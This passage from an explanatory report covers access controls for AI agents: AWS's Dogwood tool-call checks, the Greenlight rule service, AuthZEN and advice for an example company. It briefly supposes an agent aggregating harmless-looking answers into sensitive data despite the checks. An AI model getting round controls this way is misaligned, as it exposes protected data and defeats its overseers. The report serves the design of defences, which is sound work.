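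AWS's Dogwood, released in August 2026, addresses this by using the agent's earlier actions to decide whether to allow each tool call. For example, a rule could block an agent from posting publicly after it has read customer records. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells credential protection, and presents that product as the layer beneath Dogwood.

AWS also announced Greenlight, a preview service that turns rules written in ordinary language into checks on agents' actions. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports the commercial argument that automation loses much of its benefit when agents wait for people to review their decisions. AWS says mathematical proofs can show that an agent will stay within its rules, but a proof can't show that the rules are right. A company that writes "Never share customer data", for example, still has to decide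 whether an order number counts as customer data.

A new layer also leaves a gap that Surapani and colleagues found in every approach they reviewed. None used the agent's original task to limit how much it could learn in total. Their review covered work only up to mid-2026, before Dogwood's release. Rules about the order of actions should help, but an agent could still combine many harmless-looking answers into something sensitive.

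Both sides accept that a company needs identities and a check at the point of action. They differ mainly over who should decide on individual actions. A standard called AuthZEN may make that choice easier to change later, because it gives enforcement points a common way to query an outside decision service. A company can then keep its gateway and change the service behind it.

The example company should extend its existing systems for identities, tokens and revocation. It should add its own action checks only for releases and repairs, where AWS's permissions are too coarse, as the deletion-protection switch shows. It would have reason to buy a full separate layer if its agents began to combine customer data from many tools, or to work with other companies' agents that it can't add to its own directory.
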